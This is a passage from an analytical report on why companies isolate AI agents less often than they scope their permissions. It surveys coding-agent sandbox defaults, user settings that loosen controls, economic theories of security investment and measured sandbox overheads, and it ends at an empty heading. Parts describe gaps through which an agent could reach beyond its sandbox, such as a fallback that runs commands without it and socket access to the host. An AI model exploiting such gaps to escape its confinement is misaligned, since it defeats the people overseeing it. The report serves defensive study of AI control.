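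The comparison covers only two vendors, and Michael and Roesner had to infer how closed software works from how it behaved. The products also do better than the research designs at letting users change permissions later. Most of the products allow this, but only six of the 21 designs clearly do.

Vendors have since moved further towards automated review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August a second model would review the coding agent's actions on most individual and team plans. It cited, among other evidence, an experiment in which people approved most dangerous commands. By late October Anthropic was extending this review to most Claude apps. The word "opaque" fits this version less well, because Claude Code users can switch the reviewer off and Anthropic publishes a list of what it blocks by default.

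### Isolation by default in coding agents

Vendors of coding agents document their defaults in detail, and the defaults differ. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with no network access. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, now applies similar limits to the tools its agent uses to run commands and fetch web pages. Anthropic's isolation features for the user's own machine are all off until the user or employer switches them on. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor runs commands in a sandbox if they can work there, and an automated reviewer judges most of the others. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026 but kept its harness. Cursor's defaults have therefore probably carried over.

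Google's tools are closer to Claude Code. In the settings listed in *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, the sandbox is off and tool requests go to the user for review. According to *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the user has to enable a sandbox with a command flag, an environment variable or a settings file. Even then, the default profile on a Mac lets the agent read most files and use the network.

| Product | Isolation on the user's machine | How the agent gets permission |
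|---|---|---|
| Codex | On; writes only to the project folder, no network | Asks the user before leaving the sandbox |
| Zed | On for command and web-fetching tools | Asks the user for temporary exceptions |
| Cursor (Grok Build) | On for shell commands that can run inside it | Runs pre-approved calls; a model reviews most others |
| Claude Code | Off until someone enables it | A model reviews actions |
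| Antigravity CLI | Off | Asks the user to review tool requests |

A sandbox that is on by default can still allow the agent considerable access. Cursor's agent can read files outside the project unless the user or an administrator changes a setting. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox once the automated reviewer agrees. Codex has a flag that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. In all these products, a company can tighten the defaults or let its developers loosen them.

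According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, if Claude Code's optional sandbox cannot start because a required package is missing or the platform doesn't support it, the agent displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can make the agent refuse to run instead. If a company enables the sandbox for everyone but overlooks that second setting, its security team could truthfully report that sandboxing is switched on even though the sandbox may never run on some machines.

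The three best-documented products all isolate agents that run on machines the vendor manages. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines, and the user's GitHub credential is kept outside them. Codex in the cloud runs in containers, and OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. Cursor gives each cloud agent a dedicated machine. So the vendors know how to isolate these agents and routinely do so where an escape could reach their own systems, but practice varies when agents run on a customer's laptop.

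Defaults do less to promote monitoring. Codex can send a company structured records of prompts, approvals and tool results, but only if someone configures it to. Most companies in VentureBeat's surveys relied on controls bundled with their model or cloud service, so default settings like this one probably have a large effect on which safeguards they have.

In the only direct measurement of use, a third of requests to Cursor's agent on supported platforms ran in its sandbox in February 2026 (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). Cursor made its current mode the recommended default three months later, so the share has probably risen. Companies may have started using the sandbox later than individuals. When Cursor first released it on the Mac, the company offered it to subscribers on individual plans and told team and enterprise customers they would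 have to wait (*Agent Sandboxing*).

### What people put in their settings

One reason Cursor gave for building the sandbox was that users' permission lists often restricted very little. Users could already list the commands an agent could run without asking, but many had included broad ones such as zsh, a program that runs other commands. The company decided that a sandbox would be more practical than an extremely detailed permission system.

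A few published configurations for coding agents grant broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, which lets the agent do nearly anything the user can do. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,171 public repositories that hold configuration for coding agents, of which 2,660 were working setups and the rest were collections of reusable instructions. It found broad grants in the settings of 67 working setups (2.5%). Most setups had no file in which such a grant could appear, and among the 533 that had a settings file or something similar, the share was 12.6%.

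These figures describe what the files declare, but the effect depends on how a product interprets them. Both scanning programs used by Kapner and colleagues wrongly counted blanket permission for "find", a file-search command, as broad access because "find" can launch other programs. The researchers withdrew 62 findings after reading that Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use of the command.

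Private settings seem to be much looser. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. It said 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for whole programming languages, which are "essentially equivalent in practice". Depending on whether those are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule, about 48% or 24% of all users had given the agent nearly free use of the command line. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

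These figures differ from the 12.6% in public files partly because one study counts people and the other counts repositories. Colleagues can also inspect a file in a shared repository, whereas few people other than its owner ever look at a personal settings file, so a study of public files would miss the least careful settings. Anthropic published its figures while announcing a replacement for manual rules, so it had a reason to make those rules look bad. Its figures also cover both hobbyists and companies.

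Even so, this is the closest thing to direct evidence for what the surveys suggested, that many organizations have adopted permission scoping in name only. The software enforces an allow-list on every command, but the list excludes almost nothing. The many confident respondents in EMA's survey may have been describing a similar setup.

Developers also write security rules in plain English, in instruction files that the agent reads at the start of a session. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. A language model picked out 870 security rules and judged whether the product has a built-in control that could enforce each one, and two security practitioners independently labelled a sample. About 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a setting can block the command that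 publishes a software package, but no built-in control matches a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because enforcing it requires deciding what counts as a secret.

Developers may write a rule in prose because no setting covers it, and those who found a setting may have used it and written nothing, so the low share doesn't mean that Claude Code has few controls. Yan also didn't check whether the available controls were switched on, and the search missed about a third of the eligible rules. The study does show that a sentence the software could enforce looks the same as one that depends on the model following it, and the developer can't tell which is which. Either can be called a guardrail even when no setting enforces it, so some of the organizations that told the Cloud Security Alliance they had clear guardrails may have meant a file of such sentences.

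People loosen sandboxes too. The software firm makandra found that Claude Code couldn't run its tests inside the sandbox, so it published a setting that gives the agent access to every Unix socket on the machine. Programs on the same computer use these sockets to exchange data, and Anthropic warns that access to the wrong one, such as the socket that controls Docker, can give the agent access to the whole host. The firm judged the risk acceptable because the agent would otherwise have to run unsandboxed more often. That may well be the right choice, but a survey would count the firm as using sandboxes without showing that it had loosened them.

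### Coding agents and business systems

Isolation is thus fairly common in coding agents, at least as an available feature, and several vendors now turn it on for all users. It may not be as common in agents that handle refunds or payroll. A coding agent works mostly with files and commands on one machine, where the operating system can confine it to a project folder. The vendor can build that restriction once for each operating system and ship it to every customer.

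This still took considerable work. On the Mac, Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines, which started too slowly and used too much memory, and containers, which would run only Linux programs. They settled on a sandboxing tool that Apple had deprecated in 2016, and had to use different methods on Linux and Windows. But Cursor's customers did not have to repeat any of this work. By contrast, an agent inside a company's billing system reaches databases, mail and payment services that are connected differently in every company, so a vendor can't ship one boundary that fits them all.

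The boundaries that vendors do ship mostly don't cover those connections. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, like many others, covers only shell commands. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine also confines its connectors to outside tools, but the agent can still do whatever the remote service permits. Codex can ask for approval when a connector's own description lists a call as having side effects, but this check works only if the description is accurate. ChatGPT's agent mode is the clearest example. Its browser runs on a remote machine, away from the user's files, but that didn't stop the agent from opening the user's Gmail.

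Isolation also makes coding agents more convenient to use, but it may not do the same for business agents. Betts and colleagues found that agents in the sandbox stopped to ask for permission 40% less often, because they could run most commands freely inside it. A support agent that pauses before issuing a refund would still have to pause in a sandbox, since the refund takes place outside it.

The timing of VentureBeat's surveys gives some reason to think that respondents had business agents in mind, or at least weren't counting the sandboxes bundled with coding tools. Codex already isolated its agent by default, and Cursor adopted its current default at the end of May 2026. If companies were counting coding agents, the new defaults should have increased reported isolation. The later wave shows no sign of that increase, though it isn't closely comparable with the June survey.

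## Economic explanations for uneven adoption

Most economic accounts of uneven adoption assume that a company adds a safeguard when the safeguard reduces the company's own expected loss by more than it costs. Expected loss is the probability of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do. The cost includes setup, upkeep and lost productivity. Executives seem to think in roughly these terms. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed finance, technology and security chiefs and found that they mainly expressed the risk of a breach as expected loss.

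A company that follows this rule can still neglect a useful safeguard. It may ignore losses that fall on other people, or the employee who decides may gain nothing by preventing a loss, or nobody may be able to tell whether the safeguard works. The company may also have calculated correctly that isolation isn't worth the money.

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, and real costs may differ considerably. A company runs a customer-support agent that exposes it to an expected loss of $2 million a year. Permission scoping would remove 30% of that loss, or $600,000, at a cost of $200,000 a year, so the company gains $400,000. Isolation would remove 40% of the remaining $1.4 million, or $560,000, but it costs $700,000. The company would lose $140,000 by adding isolation, so it adopts only scoping.

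| Decision | Loss prevented | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping, with nothing else in place | $600,000 | $200,000 | +$400,000 |
| Isolation, after scoping | $560,000 | $700,000 | −$140,000 |
| The same, counting outsiders' losses | $840,000 | $700,000 | +$140,000 |
| The same, for the company alone, at a provider's lower price | $560,000 | $450,000 | +$110,000 |
| Isolation, with nothing else in place | $800,000 | $700,000 | +$100,000 |
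| Scoping, after isolation | $360,000 | $200,000 | +$160,000 |

The third row adds customers and other outsiders, who face an expected loss of $1 million without either safeguard. If the safeguards reduce that loss in the same proportions as the company's, scoping lowers it to $700,000 and isolation would then save outsiders another $280,000. Society as a whole would gain $140,000 from isolation, but the company would still lose $140,000 because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit.

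In the fourth row, a provider offers isolation for $450,000, so the company now gains by buying it, even though the threat and the company's concern for its customers have not changed.

The last two rows show what happens if the company considers isolation first. Isolation then removes 40% of the full $2 million and pays for itself. Scoping still pays for itself afterwards, so a company that decides on one safeguard at a time adopts both. This leaves it $260,000 better off than with neither, but scoping alone would have left it $400,000 better off. The company might later notice this and dismantle its sandboxes, but doing so saves nothing if more than $140,000 of isolation's $700,000 cost is setup money it can't recover. Two companies with identical agents and costs can therefore end up with different safeguards because they considered them in a different order.

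This result depends on how much the two safeguards overlap. The example assumes that isolation removes 40% of whatever loss scoping leaves behind. If the two stopped entirely different attacks, isolation would prevent $800,000 of losses whether it was adopted first or second, and the company would gain $100,000 by adding it to scoping. The support agent described earlier partly fits this case, since scoped credentials stop an export through the database tool, while a sandbox stops a script that searches for stored passwords. A company that thinks of isolation as a second layer against the same attack will undervalue it.

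Few companies in VentureBeat's later survey had both safeguards. This may be partly because the safeguards overlap, so a company that has one gains less from adding the other.

### The optimal amount to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned the adoption rule into a formula. They consider a company with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. An attack occurs with probability t and costs the company λ if it succeeds, and L is the product of the two. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. Spending z dollars lowers that probability to S(z, v). The expected net benefit of the spending is then:

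[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar prevents less loss than the one before, so the company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the company should spend nothing.

The paper then uses two families of functions for S, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing, and often much less. In the first family, with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, a company that is certain to succumb to any attack should spend $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss. If its vulnerability is one half, it should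 spend about $41,000, or 21%.

For the second family, with the same values of α and L, the company should spend nothing on protecting information whose vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. When vulnerability is very high, a given sum hardly reduces the chance of a breach. This might explain why some companies don't protect their most exposed agents. An agent that reads strangers' messages, holds customer records and sends email may be so hard to secure that the money is better spent elsewhere, although in that case the company should also ask whether to run the agent at all.

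The 37% figure is popular but does not hold in general. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it applies beyond the functions they chose. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) showed that it doesn't by constructing a function that meets all their conditions and justifies spending up to nearly 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition raises the figure to close to 100%. Willemson also saw no reason to believe that either of Gordon and Loeb's original families of functions describes any real system.

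A large fixed cost is a simpler case in which the 37% bound fails. If a single safeguard costs $1 million and removes 90% of a $2 million expected loss, a company should buy it, even though it would spend 50% of that loss. A cost above 37% of the expected loss is therefore not enough reason to reject isolation.

Fixed costs also make the model useful for explaining uneven adoption. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company already has some security infrastructure and can add to it a little at a time. This assumption fits permission scoping fairly well, because most companies already have an identity system and staff who run it. But isolation often requires a new environment before it protects anything. Gordon and Loeb observe in a footnote that a large enough fixed cost would stop all investment, even when the spending that follows would be productive.

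On this account, companies with many agents should isolate more, because they can spread the cost of one environment over all their agents. VentureBeat's June survey instead found less isolation at larger companies, but its sample was too small to be strong evidence. More basically, companies rarely know the numbers the formula needs. In Gordon and colleagues' own survey, firms of all kinds had trouble estimating their future losses from breaches, and finance chiefs were more pessimistic than technology chiefs about whether such losses could be estimated at all. The formula may therefore be more useful for advising companies than for explaining their behavior.

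### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker. The computer scientist Ross Anderson made externalities and other bad incentives central to the study of security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he argued that security problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. He cited the economist Hal Varian, who thought people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

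Anderson's main example is cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. Yet the American banks spent less on security than the European ones. Liability seems to have affected what banks bought and how carefully they used it more than how much they spent. If AI agents are similar, the share of a security budget devoted to them is a poor measure of whether companies are protecting their customers.

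In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines to air pollution because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full consequences. They also describe the opposite case, in which one person's precautions protect everyone else. Once enough car owners in a city had installed a hidden tracking device called LoJack, car theft plummeted because thieves could no longer tell which cars were safe to steal and sell. Someone who benefits from other people's precautions has less reason to pay for their own. Security measures therefore spread more easily when each adopter gains something directly, as companies did with the protocols SSH and IPsec.

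Gordon and colleagues asked executives about externalities and found that companies gave them little or no weight when deciding what to spend. This supports the theory's main assumption, but it doesn't explain why companies would neglect isolation more than permission scoping, since a company that ignores its customers' losses ignores them for both. In the worked example, outsiders' losses affect only the decision about isolation because scoping is worth buying for the company's own benefit alone. An externality can produce uneven adoption only if one safeguard is closer to not being worth buying, or if it protects outsiders more than the other does. Isolation may protect outsiders more when it stops an agent from attacking other companies' systems, but a sandbox that keeps an agent away from the company's own passwords mostly protects the company.

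Externalities do not fully explain underinvestment. Gordon and colleagues note that Target, JPMorgan Chase and Sony substantially increased their security spending only after major breaches. If the extra spending was worthwhile for the companies afterwards, some of it was probably worthwhile before. Something other than indifference to outsiders' losses must have kept them from spending more earlier.

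The theory applies to software vendors too. Anderson explains the weak security of early Windows by Microsoft's need to attract application developers, whose work mandatory security would have made harder. Anderson and Moore add that a vendor tends to provide little protection while it is building its market and more than necessary later, when security helps to lock customers in. Makers of coding agents only partly fit this pattern. They isolate agents on machines they manage themselves, while some leave isolation off on customers' laptops, but this may also be because a standard environment in the vendor's own data centre is cheaper to build. OpenAI and Cursor also turned their sandboxes on by default while still competing hard for developers, which is when vendors should provide the least protection according to the theory.

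### Work with nothing to show for it

A developer who spends a week connecting an agent to the billing system has a new feature to demonstrate. A developer who spends the week isolating that agent has, with luck, nothing to report. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this matters when an employer rewards results. (The "agent" in their title is a hired person, not software.)

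In their model, a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some results better than others. A bonus for the measurable task makes the worker try harder at it, partly by taking effort from the rest. Their example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests didn't measure. If the second task can't be measured at all, the best bonus rate for the first is proportional to:

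B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. The bonus should be smaller when the unmeasured task is more valuable and when the two tasks compete more for the worker's time. If time spent on one task comes entirely out of time for the other, and the employer needs some of both, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

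Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that sensible employers will see the danger that safeguards will be neglected and act to prevent it. An employer can weaken the rewards for shipping features, forbid some competing activities, or assign the hard-to-measure work to a separate job. Most large companies have done the last of these by setting up security teams. Anyone who blames neglect on rewards for visible output therefore has to explain why these remedies failed.

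Organizations plausibly neglect isolation because it needs work from developers, whose managers judge them on features. Security teams can do most permission scoping alone, so a separate security job protects scoping from competing incentives much better than it protects isolation. This explanation is inferred from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and they did not test it. It would be weaker at a company where a platform team supplies sandboxes that need no work from developers.

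Senior executives can have the same bias. Gordon and colleagues argue that most of them prefer projects that raise revenue to projects that save costs, because stock market investors watch revenue growth. The paper adds that managers who ask for security money are often at a disadvantage in competing for funds, because they have a technical background and little financial training. But this bias works against every safeguard, so it can't explain why a company would pay for monitoring and not for sandboxes, unless monitoring looks like more of an achievement because it produces visible alerts.

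### Compatibility and slow uptake of prevention

Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas and products spread, proposed five attributes that influence how quickly people adopt them. According to UF/IFAS's *Planned Behavior Change*, these include relative advantage over what came before, complexity, compatibility with people's experience, needs and values, and observability (how easily others can see the results). The fifth is how easily people can try the idea or product before committing to it.

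Permission scoping fits how companies already work. They have issued accounts to employees for decades and decided what each account may open, and an agent can look like one more account. Isolation fits less well because it requires business software teams to think of an agent as code that might attack its own machine. Cloud engineers are familiar with that idea, but it is strange to people working in areas such as accounts payable.

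Rogers also identified preventive innovations as a group that people adopt slowly. *Healthy Food as a New Technology* summarizes his definition of a preventive innovation as an idea that people adopt now to reduce the chance of an unwanted event later. Its benefit lies in the future and may never arrive. A buyer notices the speed of a new computer the same day, but an organization that runs an agent in a sandbox and suffers no breach can't know whether the sandbox prevented one.

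Because all five safeguards are preventive, the explanation for uneven adoption has to come from differences in compatibility, complexity or visible results. Those attributes are easy to assign after the fact. If isolation had been common, a researcher could have called it compatible with the containers companies already use. To avoid this circularity, a researcher would have to rate each safeguard's compatibility at each company before looking at what the company adopted.

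Much of what Rogers calls compatibility is integration cost, which the adoption rule already counts. His theory adds to that rule only if unfamiliarity discourages companies even when integration cost is low. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens in security. According to *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, most research on preventive innovations concerns health, including the HPV vaccine and anti-smoking measures, and only a handful of studies cover other subjects such as information security.

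### The value of waiting

A company may accept that isolation is probably worthwhile and still decide to wait. In 2003, Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn proposed a "wait-and-see approach" to security spending, drawing on real options theory. In that theory, the chance to invest later has value, which a company gives up by investing now.

In another illustrative case, a company expects to run an agent for four years. Isolating it costs $1.2 million upfront, none of which can be recovered. There is an even chance that attackers will target agents of this kind, in which case isolation prevents $800,000 of losses a year. Otherwise it prevents nothing. After one year the company will know whether such agents are being targeted.

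If the company isolates the agent now, it prevents an average of $400,000 in losses a year, or $1.6 million over four years, for an average net gain of $400,000. If it waits a year, it invests only if the attacks turn out to be real, in which case it prevents $2.4 million in losses over the remaining three years, for a net gain of $1.2 million. There is an even chance of this, so waiting gains $600,000 on average. The company therefore does better by waiting, even though isolating the agent now is also profitable and waiting leaves it exposed for a year.

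Delaying security spending makes economic sense only when the spending is hard to reverse, the uncertainty is large, and the company learns something by waiting. Delay is also less attractive if security wins customers. Chronopoulos et al. (2018), in *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, describe security as a strategic decision that can give a company an advantage over its rivals, and a company that delays forgoes that advantage.

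Companies could be adopting safeguards unevenly because they wait longer to adopt the ones that are harder to undo. A company that restricts an agent's permissions can restore them in minutes, but if it moves the agent into a sandbox, it can't recover the engineering time. A sandbox rented by the hour from a cloud provider is much easier to abandon, so this explanation applies mainly to companies that build their own. Agent software is also changing so quickly that a company could reasonably worry about building a sandbox for a product it will replace within a year.

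Gordon and colleagues found some support for the theory in case studies of Target, the retailer Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and JPMorgan Chase. Companies that suffered major breaches immediately and substantially increased their security spending. Similarly, companies in VentureBeat's June survey that had experienced incidents or near-misses were three times as likely as the others to plan a purchase within 90 days.

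But besides providing information, a breach brings bad publicity, questions from legislators and, as the case studies also found, changes among senior executives. A new security chief who buys new products may be responding to the predecessor's dismissal. The four companies were chosen because they had suffered breaches, so the cases can't show how many companies invested in time and avoided one. Spending after a breach also doesn't prove that the earlier delay was calculated, because a company that had never thought about the risk would behave the same way.

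### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Anderson retells the argument with a market of 200 used cars. Half are good cars worth $3,000 each, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will pay $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on sale. Once buyers realize this, the price falls to $1,000.

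Buyers of security products often can't easily tell whether a filter would stop a determined attacker. Anderson and Moore think that software security can be even worse than a lemons market, where sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't, because the software vendor may not know how secure its product is either. Buyers then have no reason to pay more for better protection, so vendors have little reason to provide it.

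Certification doesn't reliably solve this. Under an international evaluation scheme called the Common Criteria, the vendor pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, so it can choose the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory. He also describes managers who knowingly buy inferior products from famous suppliers because they won't be fired for it. This behavior would help explain why so many companies rely on controls bundled with their AI model or cloud service, and perhaps why those who rate such controls seem content with them.

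The lemons theory explains poor quality better than it explains missing isolation. Bad products stay on sale in a lemons market, so companies should have many weak sandboxes rather than none. Guardrails are also probably harder to judge than sandboxes, yet companies use them widely. An engineer can check which files and destinations a sandbox blocks, but a guardrail that stopped every test attack may still fail when someone rewords the attack. Good isolation tools such as gVisor and Firecracker are also open source and free, so a collapse in what buyers will pay can't drive them off the market. The lemons problem may still affect isolation indirectly, because managers who can't tell that a bundled guardrail is weaker than a sandbox may believe they already have the protection a sandbox would give them.

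### The price of users' time

Security staff often give no weight to other people's time. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ordinary users are therefore right to ignore much of the security advice they receive. Advice is worth following only if the burden of following it is less than the harm to a victim multiplied by the reduction in the user's chance of becoming one. Security experts tend to compare the burden with the worst-case harm instead.

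Herley's figures for phishing, in which fake websites steal people's passwords, show that a precaution can take far more time than it saves. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and he assumed that each lost ten hours recovering. Averaged over all users, that is about 2.2 minutes a year. If everyone spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses to avoid phishing, they would each spend 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much.

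The working time lost to a safeguard can easily be worth more than its purchase price. Suppose a sandbox breaks developers' tools, and each of 100 developers loses ten minutes a day. At $100 an hour and 230 working days a year, the lost time is worth about $383,000, more than half of the $700,000 that isolation costs in the worked example. If the security team decides whether to buy the sandbox and considers only its own budget, it will ignore this cost. The company will then adopt too many burdensome safeguards on paper, and the staff they burden will find ways around them.

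This makes Herley's argument a better explanation of bypassed safeguards than of missing ones. It fits human approval particularly well. Herley knew of no evidence that a browser's certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, since practically all the warnings people saw were false alarms. Most prompts to approve an agent's action are presumably also about harmless actions, and many Claude Code users have written rules to avoid these prompts. Isolation can reduce interruptions, as it did for Cursor's sandboxed agents, so on Herley's reasoning users should have welcomed the sandbox wherever it didn't break their work.

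Herley's argument depends on users bearing the average harm, and in his examples they bore less because banks refunded most fraud losses. An employee who approves an agent's prompt without reading it is in a similar position. If the agent then exports the customer database, the company and its customers suffer most of the damage. Approving the prompt unread may therefore be sensible for the employee but bad for everyone else. Herley noted that people knew little about the actual rates of harm, and he warned readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

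### When doing without isolation is sensible

A simpler explanation, which requires neither bad incentives nor ignorance, is that many companies have no good reason to isolate their agents. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the right amount to spend on security is zero when the potential loss is small enough. Herley's argument against worst-case thinking suggests a similar conclusion.

With the same costs and percentages as in the worked example, scoping is worth buying whenever the company's initial expected loss exceeds about $670,000, while adding isolation is worthwhile only above $2.5 million. Every company between those two figures will restrict its agents' permissions but not isolate them, a choice that makes financial sense for the company. Well-managed companies could therefore produce the pattern in VentureBeat's surveys.

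Some of those companies would still be harming others. If outsiders' losses are always half as large as the company's, society gains from isolation once the company's own expected loss exceeds about $1.7 million. A company with a smaller expected loss makes a sound choice for everyone by skipping isolation, but one with an expected loss between $1.7 million and $2.5 million saves money at other people's expense. Researchers can't distinguish these two groups using a survey that counts only which safeguards companies have.

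Low risk probably explains much of the pattern, because many of the "agents" that companies have deployed are simple tools. It can't explain all of it, given how many companies in VentureBeat's June survey reported an incident or near-miss.

Companies can also mistake a rare danger for a small one. A 1% annual chance of a $100 million loss adds $1 million a year to the expected loss. Yet about 90% of companies facing that risk would get through ten years without suffering the loss, and their experience would seem to confirm that their agents were safe. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model because companies can't reasonably treat them as just another expense. The model therefore supports doing without isolation only for an agent that can cause moderate damage, not for one that could bankrupt the company, however unlikely that is.

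### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and all of them are compatible with the bare fact that companies scope permissions more often than they isolate agents. They do differ in what should change a company's behaviour, or in where neglect should appear:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| High fixed cost | Isolation spreads when setup becomes cheaper, and first at companies with many agents to share the cost |
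| Externalities | Isolation spreads after a law or contract makes companies pay for customers' losses, with its price unchanged |
| Rewards for visible output | Isolation increases at a company that starts giving developers credit for it, with no new budget |
| Compatibility | Companies already used to containers isolate their agents more, even when isolation is free and ready-made for everyone |
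| Value of waiting | An incident at one company leads similar companies to isolate their agents |
| Lemons | Published results from independent break-out tests lead buyers to pay more for stronger products |
| Unpriced user effort | Companies install sandboxes and staff bypass them, but less often when the sandbox interrupts them less |
| Sound choice | Companies isolate powerful agents and leave weak ones alone, and the unisolated agents do little harm to anyone |

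Companies may be putting off isolation until they know more about the threat. An incident at another company tests this explanation better than an incident at their own, because both provide information about the threat but only the second can get executives fired. The test is imperfect. A board that reads about a rival's breach may start asking questions, and executives would then increase isolation because the board would notice the work.

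It is hard to tell whether a price cut caused a rise in adoption when other things changed at the same time. When a provider adds a sandbox to a product its customers already use, it lowers the setup cost, saves developers some effort and makes isolation more compatible with existing systems. Any of these changes could explain a later rise in adoption. A provider could separate them by changing one thing at a time, for instance by cutting the price for some randomly chosen customers and offering others free help with integration. Cursor's release of its sandbox to individual subscribers before companies slightly resembled such an experiment, but the two groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to reveal much about the cause.

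## Measured costs of isolation, permission scoping and human approval

Isolation got its reputation for slowness in the early years of cloud computing, when providers ran applications in full virtual machines. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) describes how many companies later moved to containers, which were more efficient and had more tools. MicroVMs such as Firecracker were an attempt to restore the stronger isolation of virtual machines without their long startup times.

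A sandbox adds little to the time or money that many agents already use, so slowness and expense are probably not the main reason companies seldom isolate their agents. Sandbox users complain more about network connections, missing logins and difficulty moving files in or out.

### Starting a new machine for every tool call

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls to finish a task, and the company starts a new microVM for each one. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. At an assumed 125 milliseconds each, the 40 boots take 5 seconds. If the model takes 4 seconds to generate each call, or 160 seconds in total, booting the microVMs adds about 3%.

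However, a machine may need more time after booting before it is ready to work. Moore and Zenla, whose employer Edera sells isolation software, timed the full startup of a container. Docker took 381 milliseconds. Edera's product took 740 milliseconds longer because it also had to start a virtual machine with its own operating system. Forty of these extra delays would add almost 30 seconds to the task. Although this is a vendor's benchmark, Edera had no reason to exaggerate its product's lag behind Docker.

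Loading the software that the agent's code needs also takes time. A container starts from an image, a package of all the files it will use. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages on a host that had no copy of the image. This took 17.4 seconds, 15 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the part of the image that held the packages. Restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of a sandbox's memory) with one of the packages already loaded took them between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds.

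Some agents try an approach, go back to an earlier state if it fails, and try something else. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives timings for two sandboxes built on virtual machines. One took 0.84 seconds to save the machine's state and 0.64 seconds to restore it, and the other took 1.07 and 0.42 seconds. An agent that saved and restored its machine at each of 40 calls would spend about a minute doing so.

| Arrangement | Delay | Added to 160 seconds of model time |
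|---|---|---|
| One microVM for the whole task | 0.125 s, once | 0.1% |
| A new microVM for each call | 0.125 s, 40 times | 3.1% |
| A restored snapshot for each call (Sivaraman and colleagues, slowest case) | 0.42 s, 40 times | 10.5% |
| One container with an image the host lacks (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 17.4 s, once | 10.9% |
| Edera instead of Docker for each call (Moore and Zenla) | 0.74 s, 40 times | 18.5% |
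| A virtual machine saved and restored at each call (*DeltaBox*) | 1.5 s, 40 times | 37% |

The timings come from different hardware and software, so they give a range and don't rank the products.

Agents usually keep one sandbox for a whole task rather than starting a new machine for each call, because later calls depend on files that earlier calls created. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) reports that the median microVM at the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek lasted 15.5 minutes. Even a 17.4-second start is less than 2% of that time.

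Companies can also hide the delay. Agent software normally waits for the model to finish before it prepares the sandbox, and *SpecBox* (2026) identifies this wait as the main cause of slow tool calls. It proposes starting the sandbox most likely to be needed while the model is still generating text. In the example, a 125-millisecond start would fit easily within the 4 seconds the model takes.

The sandbox may even save time for agents that go back and start again. *DeltaBox* measured 14.2 seconds for the alternative of copying the files back, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions.

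### Workloads that do much worse

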